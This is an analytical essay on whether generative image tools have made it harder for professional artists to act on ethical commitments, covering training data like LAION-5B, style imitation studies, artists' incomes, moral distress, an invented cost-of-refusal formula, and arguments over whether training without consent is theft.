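# Generative AI Tools and the Ethical Choices of Professional Artists

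## The tools, the artists and their ethical commitments

Generative AI tools are programs that produce images, text, sound or video from a written prompt or an example, using a model trained on existing work. They reached the general public in 2022. As of late 2026, they are part of the software professional artists use, the commissions they take and the markets they sell in. Professional artists here are people who earn all or part of their living from creative work. Many of them object to how companies made the tools or to the tools' effect on colleagues' incomes. Others use the tools gladly, and some both object to them and use them. The question of whether the tools have made it harder for artists to act on their ethical commitments mostly concerns illustrators, designers, photographers and concept artists (who draw the characters and settings of a game or film before production begins),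 though musicians, writers and film workers face versions of it too.

### How an image model learns from other people's pictures

Image models learn from pictures paired with text that describes them. The best-documented collection of such pairs comes from LAION, a German non-profit. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted images that had alt-text, the short description a site's author attaches to a picture so that screen readers can read it aloud. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each text fit its picture, and discarded the poor matches. From about 50 billion images, they kept some 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

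No step in this procedure involved consulting the person who made the picture. A watercolour on an illustrator's portfolio site, captioned "forest dragon" with the illustrator's name, could become a training example just as a shop's product photo could. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the collection for academic research only, but their paper lists Stable Diffusion, the image model that Stability AI released in August 2022, among the models trained on subsets of it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts that LAION later reissued the collection, at about 5.5 billion pairs, after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse material. The revision did not address copyright.

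Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In rough outline, the training software compresses a picture to save computation, adds random noise to it, and has a neural network predict that noise with the help of the picture's caption. The software adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly after each wrong prediction. After a very large number of rounds, the predictions are good enough to make new pictures. The user writes a caption, which can be one nobody has written before, and the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time until a new picture is left.

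After training, an image model holds a set of numbers, not an archive of pictures. In November 2025 the English High Court found that Stable Diffusion keeps no copies of its training pictures, according to *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The models can still produce near-copies, and duplicates in the training data make this more likely.

A model doesn't need a stored copy to imitate a style either. If enough captions pair an artist's name with pictures that share a look, the network learns to associate the two, and a prompt containing the name will reproduce the look. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many pictures are enough. Training a new model for every count would have cost millions of dollars, so they compared styles that already differed in how often they occurred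 in LAION's data. They had three versions of Stable Diffusion generate a thousand images for each of 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, scored the images for similarity to the real work, and looked for the count at which the score jumped. The jump came between 112 and 241 pictures, depending on the model version and the set of styles.

The method assumes that every picture affects the model equally, which is surely not exactly true. Only one art expert checked the style scores by eye, over 20 styles, though the agreement was close. The threshold of 241 pictures is still informative as an order of magnitude, and an illustrator who has posted captioned work online for ten years may well have passed it.

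Newer tools can imitate an artist without the artist's name. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a few examples, can teach an existing model a particular subject or manner, and current image models accept a reference picture along with the prompt. For *Back to Back with a Copy*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) uploaded three works by each of twelve contemporary artists, with permission, to Google's Gemini and asked it for imitations. When the artists graded how far they recognised their own visual language in the results, the average was 4.99 out of 10, 1.41 points higher than they had given ChatGPT's attempts. Their average grade for artistic value was 4.26, lower than for ChatGPT's attempts.

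Some of the imitations failed because they lost the original's meaning. Ciprian Mureşan had painted communist youth pioneers as villains to mock Romanian propaganda of the 1980s, and both models turned them back into patriotic drummers. Most of the twelve artists belong to one gallery, so the averages are weak evidence about, for instance, commercial illustrators, whose work may be easier to imitate.

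### Three steps into professional work

In 2022, AI image generators were separate products that artists could choose not to use. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 each produced pictures from typed prompts. Stable Diffusion could also be downloaded, so hobbyists could fine-tune it at home on a chosen artist's work.

From 2023, software companies added the same ability to programs that artists already used. With generative fill in Adobe's Photoshop, a familiar example, the user selects part of an image and types what should be there, and the software paints it in. Built-in features like this mean that artists decide whether to use generative AI more often and over smaller edits. A retoucher who would never generate a whole picture may use one to remove a lamp post, and an artist who wants to avoid generative AI altogether now has to do so inside the program they rely on for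 their income.

Then, in March 2025, OpenAI introduced an image model that worked from sketches and other pictures as well as text, and let users ask for changes in ordinary sentences. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes the spring 2026 version, which could make up to eight images with the same characters from one prompt, enough for a storyboard or several pages of a children's book. OpenAI did not disclose how it had built that version, so the account of training above fits the open models of 2022 better than the newest commercial ones. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026), OpenAI promised that earlier edits would hold as users asked for more, and put output at more than 3 billion images a week. By 4 November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), weekly output had reached 4 billion.

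The other development of 2026 is the agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step jobs. *Adobe Brings Creative Agent to Photoshop, Premiere, and More* (iClarified, 2026) reports that Adobe expanded its agent into its main professional programs in June. On 10 November Adobe (2026) listed it as available in Illustrator, the layout program InDesign, After Effects and the video editor Premiere, where it can, for example, adjust colour across a whole sequence of clips. Adobe also previewed a connection that lets other companies' agents edit a user's Photoshop files with the layers intact.

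In a second announcement that day, Adobe (2026) said that Firefly, its AI studio, offers models from Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and Kling alongside its own. If the user doesn't pick a model, the agent can choose one for the job. Artists who care what a model was trained on therefore need to check the model setting.

### How artists earn

Visual artists usually live on a mix of four kinds of income. A commission is a fee for a particular piece, such as a book cover, a portrait or a poster. Employment means a salary from a game studio, an advertising agency or a publisher. Under a licence, the artist keeps a picture and sells the right to use it, often through an agency such as Getty Images, which licenses photographs, videos and illustrations (TechnoLlama, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Artists also sell originals, prints, comics and subscriptions directly to admirers.

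Artists move between kinds of employment. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) follows the same Chinese painters from 2021 to 2025. One made game art for a large company in all five years, while another illustrated for a small company until 2024 and by 2025 was doing concept design for private clients. Many artists earn modest incomes. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) gives US census figures of 144,000 people in the category of artists and related workers, with an average salary of $57,958 (about $67,000 for men and $46,000 for women).

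A freelancer and a studio employee can hold the same view of generative tools and still face quite different decisions. The freelancer picks the software and can turn down a job, but each refusal means losing the fee and perhaps the client. An employee gets a salary whether or not a particular task is distasteful, and has colleagues and sometimes a union for support. But the employer chooses the programs and the production process and usually owns the finished drawings, so it may also decide whether anyone trains a model on them and what the customer hears about it. An employee who objects may have to refuse an instruction. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professionals and found pressure from clients, bosses and peers, though a freelancer may have no boss and an in-house animator may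 never deal with clients.

Licensing and direct sales raise other problems. A photographer who licenses ten thousand pictures through an agency depends on the agency's contract for any say over whether they are used to train AI. An artist who sells prints directly to followers is accountable to buyers who may want the work partly because a particular person made it by hand.

### Five commitments

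Artists who object to generative tools do so for different reasons. One way to sort their objections is by what would have to change for the artists to drop them.

Take the commitment to the people whose work trained the model. It has three parts, which tend to get run together. Consent means that the maker of the model asked first, credit that the maker names the sources, and compensation that the maker pays. These come apart easily: a company could send a flat fee to everyone in a dataset without having asked any of them, or could obtain permission through a contract clause that few contributors read. A licensed model, one whose maker says that the training data was licensed, owned or in the public domain, goes some way to meeting this objection. (Whether someone who merely uses an unlicensed model shares the blame is a question about complicity, and a harder one.)

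Artists' objections to generative AI are not always about money. Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson (2025), in *Understanding artists’ perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness*, argue that many artists want others to use and share their work, and that the harm comes from a company breaking the good faith in which they shared it. This is an interpretation of survey answers, but it fits the complaint in the title of *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study based on interviews with 15 queer artists about refusing generative AI.

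Solidarity with artists who lose work is separate from concern about how training data was obtained. A publisher can replace a cover illustrator with a model trained only on pictures licensed under signed contracts, and the illustrator is no better off. An artist moved by solidarity wants to know what the picture is for and who would otherwise have been hired to make it, and where the training data came from hardly matters.

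Honesty towards clients and audiences depends on what people believe about a picture. Whatever tool artists use, they can meet this commitment through disclosure, which means telling a client, employer or audience that AI had a part in the work. An artist who lets a buyer think such a piece is hand-painted breaks the commitment, even if the model was fully licensed.

Care for craft concerns the artist's own skill and judgement, so an artist can feel it has lapsed even when no one else is harmed. The artists who graded Gemini's imitations for Dinu and colleagues talked in these terms. Oana Năstăsache complained of muddy colours and surfaces with no sense of composition, and Ion Grigorescu called one result "closer to forgery than to *pastiche*". Adobe's promise that professionals remain "in the director's chair" addresses only this concern, and not all professional artists want that role.

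The last concern is energy use. Data centres use electricity to train a model and again to generate each picture, so even a small amount per picture adds up across billions of pictures a week. Dinu and colleagues list ecological harm among the problems of AI art but don't quantify it. Consent and disclosure don't address this concern; only less use, or cleaner and more efficient computing, would.

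The commitments can also conflict. An employee who tells a client that the studio used AI is being honest, but may cause colleagues to lose a contract.

### What artists thought in 2023

Lovato and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such views with a survey. They recruited 252 people between March and September 2023 through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont, artists' mailing lists and personal contacts, then 264 more through a commercial survey panel. After they dropped incomplete responses, 459 people remained. About 44% called themselves professional artists, and about 48% had used AI to make art. The percentages below are for respondents who agreed or strongly agreed.

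| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI models are a threat to art workers | 61.87% |
| AI art models are a positive development in the field of art | 44.88% |
| Both of the above | 22.03% |
| Model makers should have to disclose in detail what art they train on | 80.17% |
| A work in a recognisable artist's style should belong to that artist | 41.39% |
| It should belong to the person who used the model | 39.22% |
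| It should belong to the maker of the model | 26.80% |

Respondents were close to consensus on openness. They were split on the value of the tools, with 27% neutral and more than a fifth seeing them as both a good development and a threat. These two views are compatible, since an artist can like a tool and fear what employers will do with it. On pay, 50.97% said they needed no compensation for the use of their work in training. The most common single answer (22.80%) was that the respondent did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either.

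Respondents' views differed more by whether they had used the tools than by whether they were professionals. Of the 216 who had used AI to make art, 138 called it a positive development, compared with 57 of the 211 who had not. Using AI may have improved people's opinion of it, or people who already liked it may have been more likely to try it; a single survey cannot establish which. Professionals were no more hostile than other respondents. Of 198 professionals, 96 saw a positive development and 117 saw a threat. However, only nine respondents were classed as illustrators, perhaps the group most directly exposed, and photographers and designers were more favourable than sculptors and craft workers.

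Opposition is much stronger in studies from 2026. Jiang and colleagues found that most of their professionals strongly opposed using generative AI, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a study of visual artists from the same year in which 99% disliked it and 85% refused to use it. Opinion has probably hardened since 2023, when generative fill was new and agents had not arrived. The mix of amateurs and professionals does not explain the gap, given how Lovato's professionals answered. Recruitment might explain part of it, since a call for artists to discuss AI at work may well attract the angriest first. The researchers who interviewed the 15 queer artists noticed that their volunteers were disproportionately negative about AI.

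## What it means for an ethical choice to become harder

A hobbyist who strongly objects to generative tools can avoid them and lose nothing, so strong objections alone do not make the tools difficult to avoid. Whether the choice has become harder for professional artists depends on what "harder" means, and people use the word for at least five different things. All five can happen to one illustrator, such as Ines, an invented example, who paints book covers for a living and has decided not to use any model whose makers trained it on artists' pictures without asking them.

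Ines's choice becomes harder in *clarity* when she can't tell what her own rule requires. Suppose a publisher needs two more centimetres of sky at the edge of a painting, and her software offers to fill them in with a model trained on licensed pictures. She doesn't know whether the people who made those pictures understood what they were agreeing to, and finding out would take an afternoon of reading agency contracts. Refusing would be easy and cost her almost nothing, but she isn't sure her rule requires it.

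*Avoidability* is whether an artist has the option of not using the tool. In 2022 Ines could avoid image generators by not visiting their websites. Now a publisher may send her an AI-made brief, a commission whose instructions, mood board or reference image came from a generator, and ask her to paint from it. She can still refuse, but avoiding the tool now means turning down the client. Avoidability comes in degrees, depending on what an artist has to give up along with the tool: a single function, a whole program, a client or, at worst, the trade.

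*Cost* is what Ines loses by refusing. A rival who generates the first draft can deliver in four days a cover that takes her two weeks, and her publisher has started to ask for four days. Whether she can afford the loss depends on her circumstances. Losing a sum that a colleague with a well-paid spouse would hardly notice could mean Ines loses her flat. The illustrator Oscar Senonez (2026) writes in *DISCONNECTION* that integrity has a price in any trade, and that what matters now is how many illustrators are willing or able to pay it.

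*Credibility* is whether other people believe her. Ines can keep her rule and still be punished as if she had broken it. She paints a cover by hand, a reader decides that the fingers look generated, and the publisher drops her to avoid a row. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera et al., 2026) describes a Chinese commission community whose members vote on whether an artist used AI for a disputed picture. The artist may have to draw a new picture on a livestream, often with money at stake.

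*Effect* is whether Ines's refusal makes any difference. If she turns down a job that calls for generated art, the publisher can hire someone else, and the model has already been trained on existing pictures. She may refuse anyway because she wants no part in it. But if her aim is to help other artists, she needs others to refuse too. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* treats non-use as a tactic that gains power when people adopt it together.

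The five can move in opposite directions. A law that made companies publish their training data would give Ines clearer information without saving her any money. If publishers began to pay extra for hand-painted covers, she would lose less income by refusing, but dishonest artists would have more reason to lie about their methods, and publishers would have more reason to doubt hers.

### Dilemma, uncertainty, temptation and moral distress

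Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more strictly than people who apply it to any difficult decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a moral dilemma has a duty to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. A standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who wanted to fight the Germans after they had killed his brother, but was his mother's only consolation. Ines is in a dilemma if she has a child to support, the only work on offer requires a generator, and her duty to the child is exactly as strong as her duty to the artists whose pictures trained it. If refusing would only lower her income, she is not in a dilemma, even though doing her duty would cost her money.

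A temptation is a choice between right and wrong. Kidder's *How Good People Make Tough Choices* tells of a young food writer who gave in to temptation and copied an article about blueberries from an old cookbook. Her editor then faced a dilemma over whether to punish her or help her. An illustrator who considers passing off a generated cover as a painting likewise faces a temptation, and an art director who catches her and knows that she is broke may face a dilemma.

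Temptation grows as the wrong option pays better, so it closely follows the cost of doing the right thing. But people who give in often first change their minds about what is wrong. An illustrator with rent due may come to think that there was never much wrong with generated backgrounds, and neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether she thought it through or talked herself into it. From the outside, this looks just like a change in how clear the right choice is.

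The closest match to what many artists describe is moral distress, a term from nursing that the ethicist Andrew Jameton introduced in a 1984 book. Jameton (2017) recalls in *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future* that he was responding to stories from his students, some of them senior nurses. A few regretted having to perform painful procedures on patients they believed nobody could cure, such as suctioning people who had been on respirators for weeks and would not live to leave hospital. They thought they knew what was right, but the hospital kept them from doing it.

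Jameton's 1984 definition of moral distress, which Brown and Solbakk (2026) quote in *Moral distress*, requires that institutional constraints make it "nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action". He contrasted moral distress with moral dilemma and with moral uncertainty, in which people are unsure which principles apply "or even what the moral problem is". Moral uncertainty corresponds to the clarity sense of "harder". Jameton also saw distress as evidence against the hospital, a view that *The moral significance of moral distress* contrasts with later work focused mainly on the harm to staff.

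Writers on nursing have argued about the definition of moral distress ever since. Brown and Solbakk sorted 58 papers by the definition they use. In 25 of them, as in Jameton's book, the constraint comes from outside the person. Another 19 add constraints from inside, such as self-doubt or a lack of courage, and 14 use even broader definitions. Campbell and colleagues' definition, one of the widest, covers any bad feeling about oneself that comes from seeming to be involved in something morally undesirable. On that definition, an illustrator who refuses every generative tool could still suffer moral distress because her own paintings helped to train one.

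Brown and Solbakk object that such wide definitions lose sight of the experience Jameton noticed, a felt "I must" that runs into an "I can't". They think people can have this experience in dilemmas too. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* reads Jameton more strictly, as holding that distress requires a settled judgement, which someone in a dilemma hasn't reached.

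The narrower idea of moral distress is more useful for artists, with one change. Here it means knowing, or believing one knows, the right thing to do while outside constraints make it very hard to do. Adding "believing" means nobody has to settle whether the artist is right before deciding whether she is in distress. Counting only outside constraints picks out cases that an employer, a client or a lawmaker could do something about. This definition fits a studio's concept artist better than it fits Ines, who has no boss, only clients and going rates, though later writers on nursing did count cost-cutting among the constraints.

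Moral distress is a feeling, while the five senses of "harder" describe a person's situation, so distress and difficulty do not always rise together. An illustrator who stopped objecting two years ago feels no distress, however expensive refusal has become. An illustrator who grows less sure that the tools are wrong may feel less distress even though her choice has become harder in the sense of being less clear.

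The word "nearly" in Jameton's definition also matters. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. On this view, if Ines couldn't avoid generative tools, she would have no duty to avoid them and no choice that could become harder. As long as she can refuse, even if only barely, she still has the duty. She also still faces what Jameton later called a "second-order" dilemma, about what to do when one knows what is right and the institution is against it. The studio's concept artist can complain, resign, or spend her evenings drawing by hand what her colleagues generate at work.

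### The argument that the choice is harder

The argument that generative tools have made it harder for artists to act on their commitments has four premises:

1. Many artists hold commitments that the common generative tools breach.
2. Refusal, meaning deliberately not using the tools, costs artists more than it did.
3. Refusing completely is less possible than it was.
4. Other people's judgements punish artists both for using the tools and for refusing them.

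So it has become harder for these artists to do what they think is right. Since this conclusion is about acting on a commitment, someone who thinks the artists' objections are misguided can still accept it.

There is some evidence for each premise. Almost all the professionals Jiang and colleagues surveyed dislike the tools. A third report shorter deadlines, and 45% come across generated images in their work every day. Some describe art directors who blacklist AI users, while others describe bosses who push their staff to use AI. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) cites research by Bird in which market pressure led artists to adopt AI even though they opposed it. Bird calls their position a double bind, according to *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*.

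The choice becomes harder only when the same artist objects to AI tools and would lose a lot by refusing them. An artist who sells prints at conventions that ban AI may have strong commitments and lose almost nothing by keeping them. An artist at an advertising agency may lose a great deal by refusing, but the choice isn't harder for her in this sense if she has no objection to the tools. Averages over all artists can hide this, because the people who object most might be concentrated in places where they lose little by objecting.

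The premise about other people's judgements is also not straightforward. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* describes "contradictory pressures" on artists to use AI in order to survive and to avoid it in order to keep their reputation. Punishment from both sides leaves an artist worse off whatever she does, but it doesn't necessarily make refusing AI harder relative to using it. Art directors who blacklist illustrators for using AI make refusal more attractive, while bosses who demand AI make it less so. People who falsely accuse artists of using AI also make refusal less attractive.

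None of the four premises concerns clarity or effect. Even if all four are true, they support a conclusion only about cost, avoidability and credibility.

### The rival argument

One could still argue that the tools have helped principled artists. Before 2022, an illustrator who cared how the industry treated other artists had few obvious chances to act on that concern. Now she can refuse to use generative AI and say so on her website. Some buyers will seek her out for that reason. One comics artist told Jiang and colleagues that many clients came partly because the artist used no generative AI. If the illustrator objects only to training on artists' work without their consent, a model trained on licensed work may give her most of the convenience with a clear conscience.

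McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, give an economic reason to expect more buyers like these. They argue that as cheap generated work floods a market, human makers become scarce and some buyers will pay more for their work. The result is a human-made premium, the extra price, demand or esteem that work gets because it is known to be made without AI.

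The shakiest claim is that artists have something clear to refuse. Members of the commission community that Shen and colleagues studied strongly discouraged AI and expected artists to oppose it in public, yet they disagreed about whether an artist might use it for inspiration, pose references or tracing. If people that committed can't agree on these uses, Ines will have trouble deciding about her two centimetres of sky. McGurk and Khachaturov themselves doubt that the premium can support many livelihoods. They note that factories drove down the earnings of hand workers in many trades, and they find no evidence yet of a durable price premium on Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI work. Licensed models don't help an artist who objects to AI out of solidarity.

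Still, the rival argument can hold even if some artists don't benefit, as long as enough artists can live on sales to buyers who care. Whether enough can is an empirical question.

### Harder than when?

Nobody had to decide whether to use an image generator before 2022, so there is no earlier version of the choice to compare with today's. Two fair comparisons are with 2022 itself, when refusing the tools took no effort, and with earlier times when artists had to choose between their principles and earning the going rate.

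Norman Rockwell, the American illustrator famous for his *Saturday Evening Post* covers, worked from live models for 25 years. Then, according to the blog post *the two norman rockwells* (2013), he grudgingly took up photographs to compete with illustrators who already used them. In a recollection quoted in *making peace with machine* (2013), fellow illustrator William Oberhardt grabbed his arm at a dinner and said, "I hear you've gone over to the enemy." Rockwell was ashamed and mumbled a denial. Even a photographer who worked with him looked down on his "tracing techniques", although *Norman Rockwell and History Painting* (2009) points out that he changed the poses, clothes and faces. *the two norman rockwells* adds that he made no secret of the photographs, so he presumably stopped denying it.

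Pressure from competitors, contempt from peers and concealment are therefore at least as old as the camera. But photography was easier to avoid than generative AI is. Rockwell could stop using photographs, and cameras were not built into his painting tools the way generative AI is now built into some art software.

Stock pictures raised the solidarity problem without the consent problem. *If We Build It, We Will Come* explains that magazines and advertisers used to pay agencies 100 dollars or more for one use of a professional's photograph, which was already much cheaper than hiring a photographer. Then iStockPhoto, which sold amateurs' pictures, undercut its competitors by 99%, according to Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by the journalist Jeff Howe. The amateurs uploaded their pictures willingly, but a designer who bought one still helped to reduce a professional's income. Probably few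 designers were much troubled by this. If so, much of the force of the objection to generative tools may come from the missing consent, or perhaps from the fact that illustrators are now the ones losing work.

Companies in richer countries have also long sent animation and game art to studios abroad that pay much less. A concept artist whose designs went to such a studio might know almost nothing about the hours or wages there, and her refusal would have changed neither. Her position was probably no better than Ines's is now in clarity or effect. If the tools have made artists' choices harder than these older ones were, the difference is most likely in avoidability and credibility. One possible difference in credibility is that Rockwell's accuser was correct.

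### The cost of refusing, with invented numbers

Some of the disagreement between the two arguments is about amounts, and a small formula helps show which amounts matter. All the numbers below are invented.

Compare two versions of Ines's year. If she uses AI, she gains *g*, the extra income from working faster and taking more jobs. There is a chance *p* that someone exposes her, and then she loses *L*, the income that disappears when clients brand her an AI user. On average, using AI is worth *g* − *pL* to her. If she refuses, she earns the human-made premium *h*, but there is a chance *q* that someone wrongly accuses her, and then she loses *L* all the same. On average, refusing is worth *h* − *qL*. The yearly cost of refusing, *c*, is the difference:

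*c* = *g* − *pL* − *h* + *qL*

Let *g* be 8,000 dollars, *p* 0.1, *L* 30,000, *h* 2,000 and *q* 0.05. Exposure then costs a user an average of 3,000 dollars a year, and false accusation costs a refuser an average of 1,500, so *c* = 8,000 − 3,000 − 2,000 + 1,500 = 4,500. Without false accusations, *c* would be 3,000, so they account for a third of the cost of refusing, even though Ines can expect one only every twenty years.

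The formula can also be written as *c* = *g* − *h* − (*p* − *q*)*L*, so the loss from being branded protects refusers only if accusers are better than chance at telling them from users.

| Invented case | Yearly cost of refusing |
|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 4,500 |
| No false accusations (*q* = 0) | 3,000 |
| Accusers can't tell users from refusers (*p* = *q* = 0.1) | 6,000 |
| Users are three times as likely to face exposure (*p* = 0.3) | −1,500 |
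| The human-made premium triples (*h* = 6,000) | 500 |
| The gain from using AI doubles (*g* = 16,000) | 12,500 |

A negative cost means that artists gain by refusing. If accusers can't tell refusers from users, angrier peers don't change *c*, so *L* could double and the cost of refusing would still be 6,000. If accusers can tell them apart, angrier peers make refusing less costly. The main argument depends on *g* and *q* being large, and the rival argument depends on *h* and *p* being large.

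The formula compares using AI with refusing it at one moment, so it misses losses that artists suffer either way. If rivals' use of AI pushes down fees for everyone, Ines gets poorer while *c* may not change. The same cost would then be a larger share of her income. For example, 4,500 is 7.5% of 60,000 but 15% of 30,000. The gain *g* also depends on how many rivals use the tools, so each illustrator can have a reason to adopt them even if all would be better off if nobody did.

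The average loss of 1,500 a year from false accusations also hides how uneven the risk is. In most years Ines loses nothing, and then in one year she loses 30,000, which may end her career. The formula leaves out the hours she spends recording herself at work in case anyone asks, and it assumes that an artist who refuses to use AI can never clear her name after a false accusation.

Using a little AI isn't among the options either, though many artists would consider it. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments in which even slight AI involvement steeply cut the value of an artwork, so Ines might lose the whole premium by using AI to save a few hours. Changing *c* also can't represent the problems of an illustrator who can't tell whether her software uses a model she objects to, or who doubts that refusing helps anyone.

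The largest omission is the artist's commitment. Two illustrators can face the same cost of 4,500 a year, and one gives up the money without much thought while the other gives in the first time a client hesitates. It is easy to add a term *w* for the most that Ines would pay each year to keep her rule, so that she refuses as long as *w* is greater than *c*. But *w* may shrink as her colleagues give in, or grow when she finds her own paintings in a dataset, and some artists would deny that their commitment has a price. To someone who believes that using the tools wrongs other artists, a bigger gain from using them means she loses more by refusing, but it doesn't make the wrong any smaller.

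## Whether using a model trained without consent is wrong

Ines, the invented cover painter, refuses any model whose makers trained it on artists' pictures without asking. What the rule costs her is one matter, and whether she would do anything wrong by breaking it is another. The case that she would usually runs like this:

1. Companies wronged artists when they trained models on their work without consent.
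2. An artist who uses such a model contributes to that wrong, benefits from it or endorses it.
3. Doing any of these is wrong without a good enough reason.

So an artist who uses such a model without a good enough reason does something wrong. This is usually called complicity, which means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it or endorsing it. DataEthics' *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright* says that blaming users is in many ways unfair, but that they become complicit by using the services.

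Public debate is nearly all about whether the companies did wrong. There is much less discussion of how a customer shares in that wrong, which is the weaker part of the argument.

### Did training wrong the artists?

In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) asks which kind of theft protesters could mean when they call AI art theft. Some of them mean a heist. Bonner (2026), in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, quotes the artist Molly Crabapple calling generative AI "the greatest art heist in history" on *60 Minutes*, and replies that theft is a legal term that depends on taking property. Goetze agrees that the heist charge is literally false, since no artist has lost a picture, but thinks that people who attack the literal reading argue in bad faith. That seems harsh on Bonner, because Crabapple herself compared it to taking paintings from a museum.

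Using such a model might also be wrong because it is plagiarism. Models can reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but they rarely do. Passing off a generated picture as one's own work is deception, which an artist can avoid by disclosing the tool. Imitating another artist's style does more damage. Users of Stable Diffusion found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter, to their prompts, and Rutkowski has reported less interest in his commissioned work since. But beginners also imitate artists they admire, so Goetze concludes that style theft shows that some users behave badly, not that every use is theft.

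The remaining kind of theft is theft of labour. Goetze quotes a digital artist's since-deleted post about bakers who used to buy their wheat, until somebody built robots that harvest farmers' fields without permission and deliver the grain to the bakeries. Goetze then explains the theft with a theory from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. People own themselves, so they own their labour, and when they mix their labour with materials they had a right to use, they own the product. An artist's materials are techniques, ideas, stories and works in the public domain, and her labour turns them into a picture that belongs to her. Like a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain, a company that builds a model out of the picture does real work but gains no right to the product.

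Goetze discusses at length an obvious objection to calling training without consent theft. Artists learn from each other's pictures all the time and seldom ask. If using a picture without asking is theft, then nearly all art is theft, and if it isn't, the companies haven't committed theft either.

Goetze answers that consent needn't be explicit where people share an understanding of what they are agreeing to. Illustrators who post their paintings know that other artists will study them, and most are glad of that. No such understanding covered collecting billions of pictures to build a commercial generator. Goetze compares this to a social network that targets advertising using personal details people shared to keep up with friends.

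Goetze also argues from fairness. Locke allowed people to take from what is common to all only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A generator draws on its whole training set and produces pictures almost at once, while a human artist borrows from a few works at a time and paints slowly. Income therefore moves from artists, many of them poor, to some of the richest companies in the world. Goetze adds that having their wishes ignored on this scale wears away artists' self-respect.

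The argument from consent is good but not conclusive. When search engines began copying pictures from the web to show as thumbnails, no shared understanding covered that either, but people mostly came to accept it. This was presumably because a search engine sends viewers to the artist, while a generator often makes the visit unnecessary. If so, the absence of a norm doesn't by itself make a new use wrong. It matters whether the people affected have reason to accept it, which brings in the argument from fairness.

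The fairness argument, however, has little to do with theft. Goetze concedes that royalties would leave the unfair distribution in place, so the argument also counts against licensed models, as does the commitment to solidarity with artists who lose work.

### Training as learning

Many defenders of AI companies hold that training is a kind of learning and that nobody needs permission to learn. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that anyone who can lawfully access information may "read it, analyze it, and build on it". giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, likewise denies that creators can reserve a right to learn from their published work. Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke* describes the comparison with human learning in order to challenge it. In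 that comparison, a painter's apprentice copied the master's works repeatedly, and the model does the same with 5 billion images instead of a few dozen.

If extracting patterns from a picture were wrong in itself, it would be wrong for art students to learn from other artists' work. So anyone who wants to restrict model training has to find a morally relevant difference between a student and a model, and philosophers have proposed several.

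Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses two proposals by the philosopher James McIntyre. The first is that creators might have a broad right over their work, similar to a patent, but that other people's freedom of thought usually outweighs it. A model has no freedom of thought, so nothing would outweigh the right when a company trains one. McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such a broad right. His second proposal is that a website's owner may block the programs that collect training data, just as a gallery may forbid photography.

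Bozenhard objects that the gallery comparison protects owners of websites, but most artists don't own the sites where people see their work. Meta trains on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram, some dating back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator can leave Instagram, but she loses most of her audience.

Bozenhard suggests that people answer for how they use other people's work. An artist can explain why she borrowed a composition, and others can praise her for what she did with it or blame her for adding nothing. Nobody can praise or blame a model in this way. This difference is real, but the relevant comparison may be between artists and developers, who choose the training data and can answer for that choice. Bozenhard replies briefly that responsibility might then be spread too widely, and admits that no one has yet worked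 out what property right would follow. I put more weight on Goetze's simpler point that artists agreed to let other artists learn from their work, but not to its use in training models.

Another defence is that one picture has an infinitesimal effect on a model (Prindle Institute, 2025), so no single artist seems to have lost much. But the companies collected billions of pictures because together they were valuable. The same defence would excuse taking a penny from each of a billion bank accounts, since no account holder would lose a noticeable amount.

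### What the law settles

American companies defend training as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges decide whether it applies by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). In the same week another judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but suggested that the defence could fail in other cases if competing AI-generated works flooded the market. Law360's *IP Notebook* describes that theory as unsettled.

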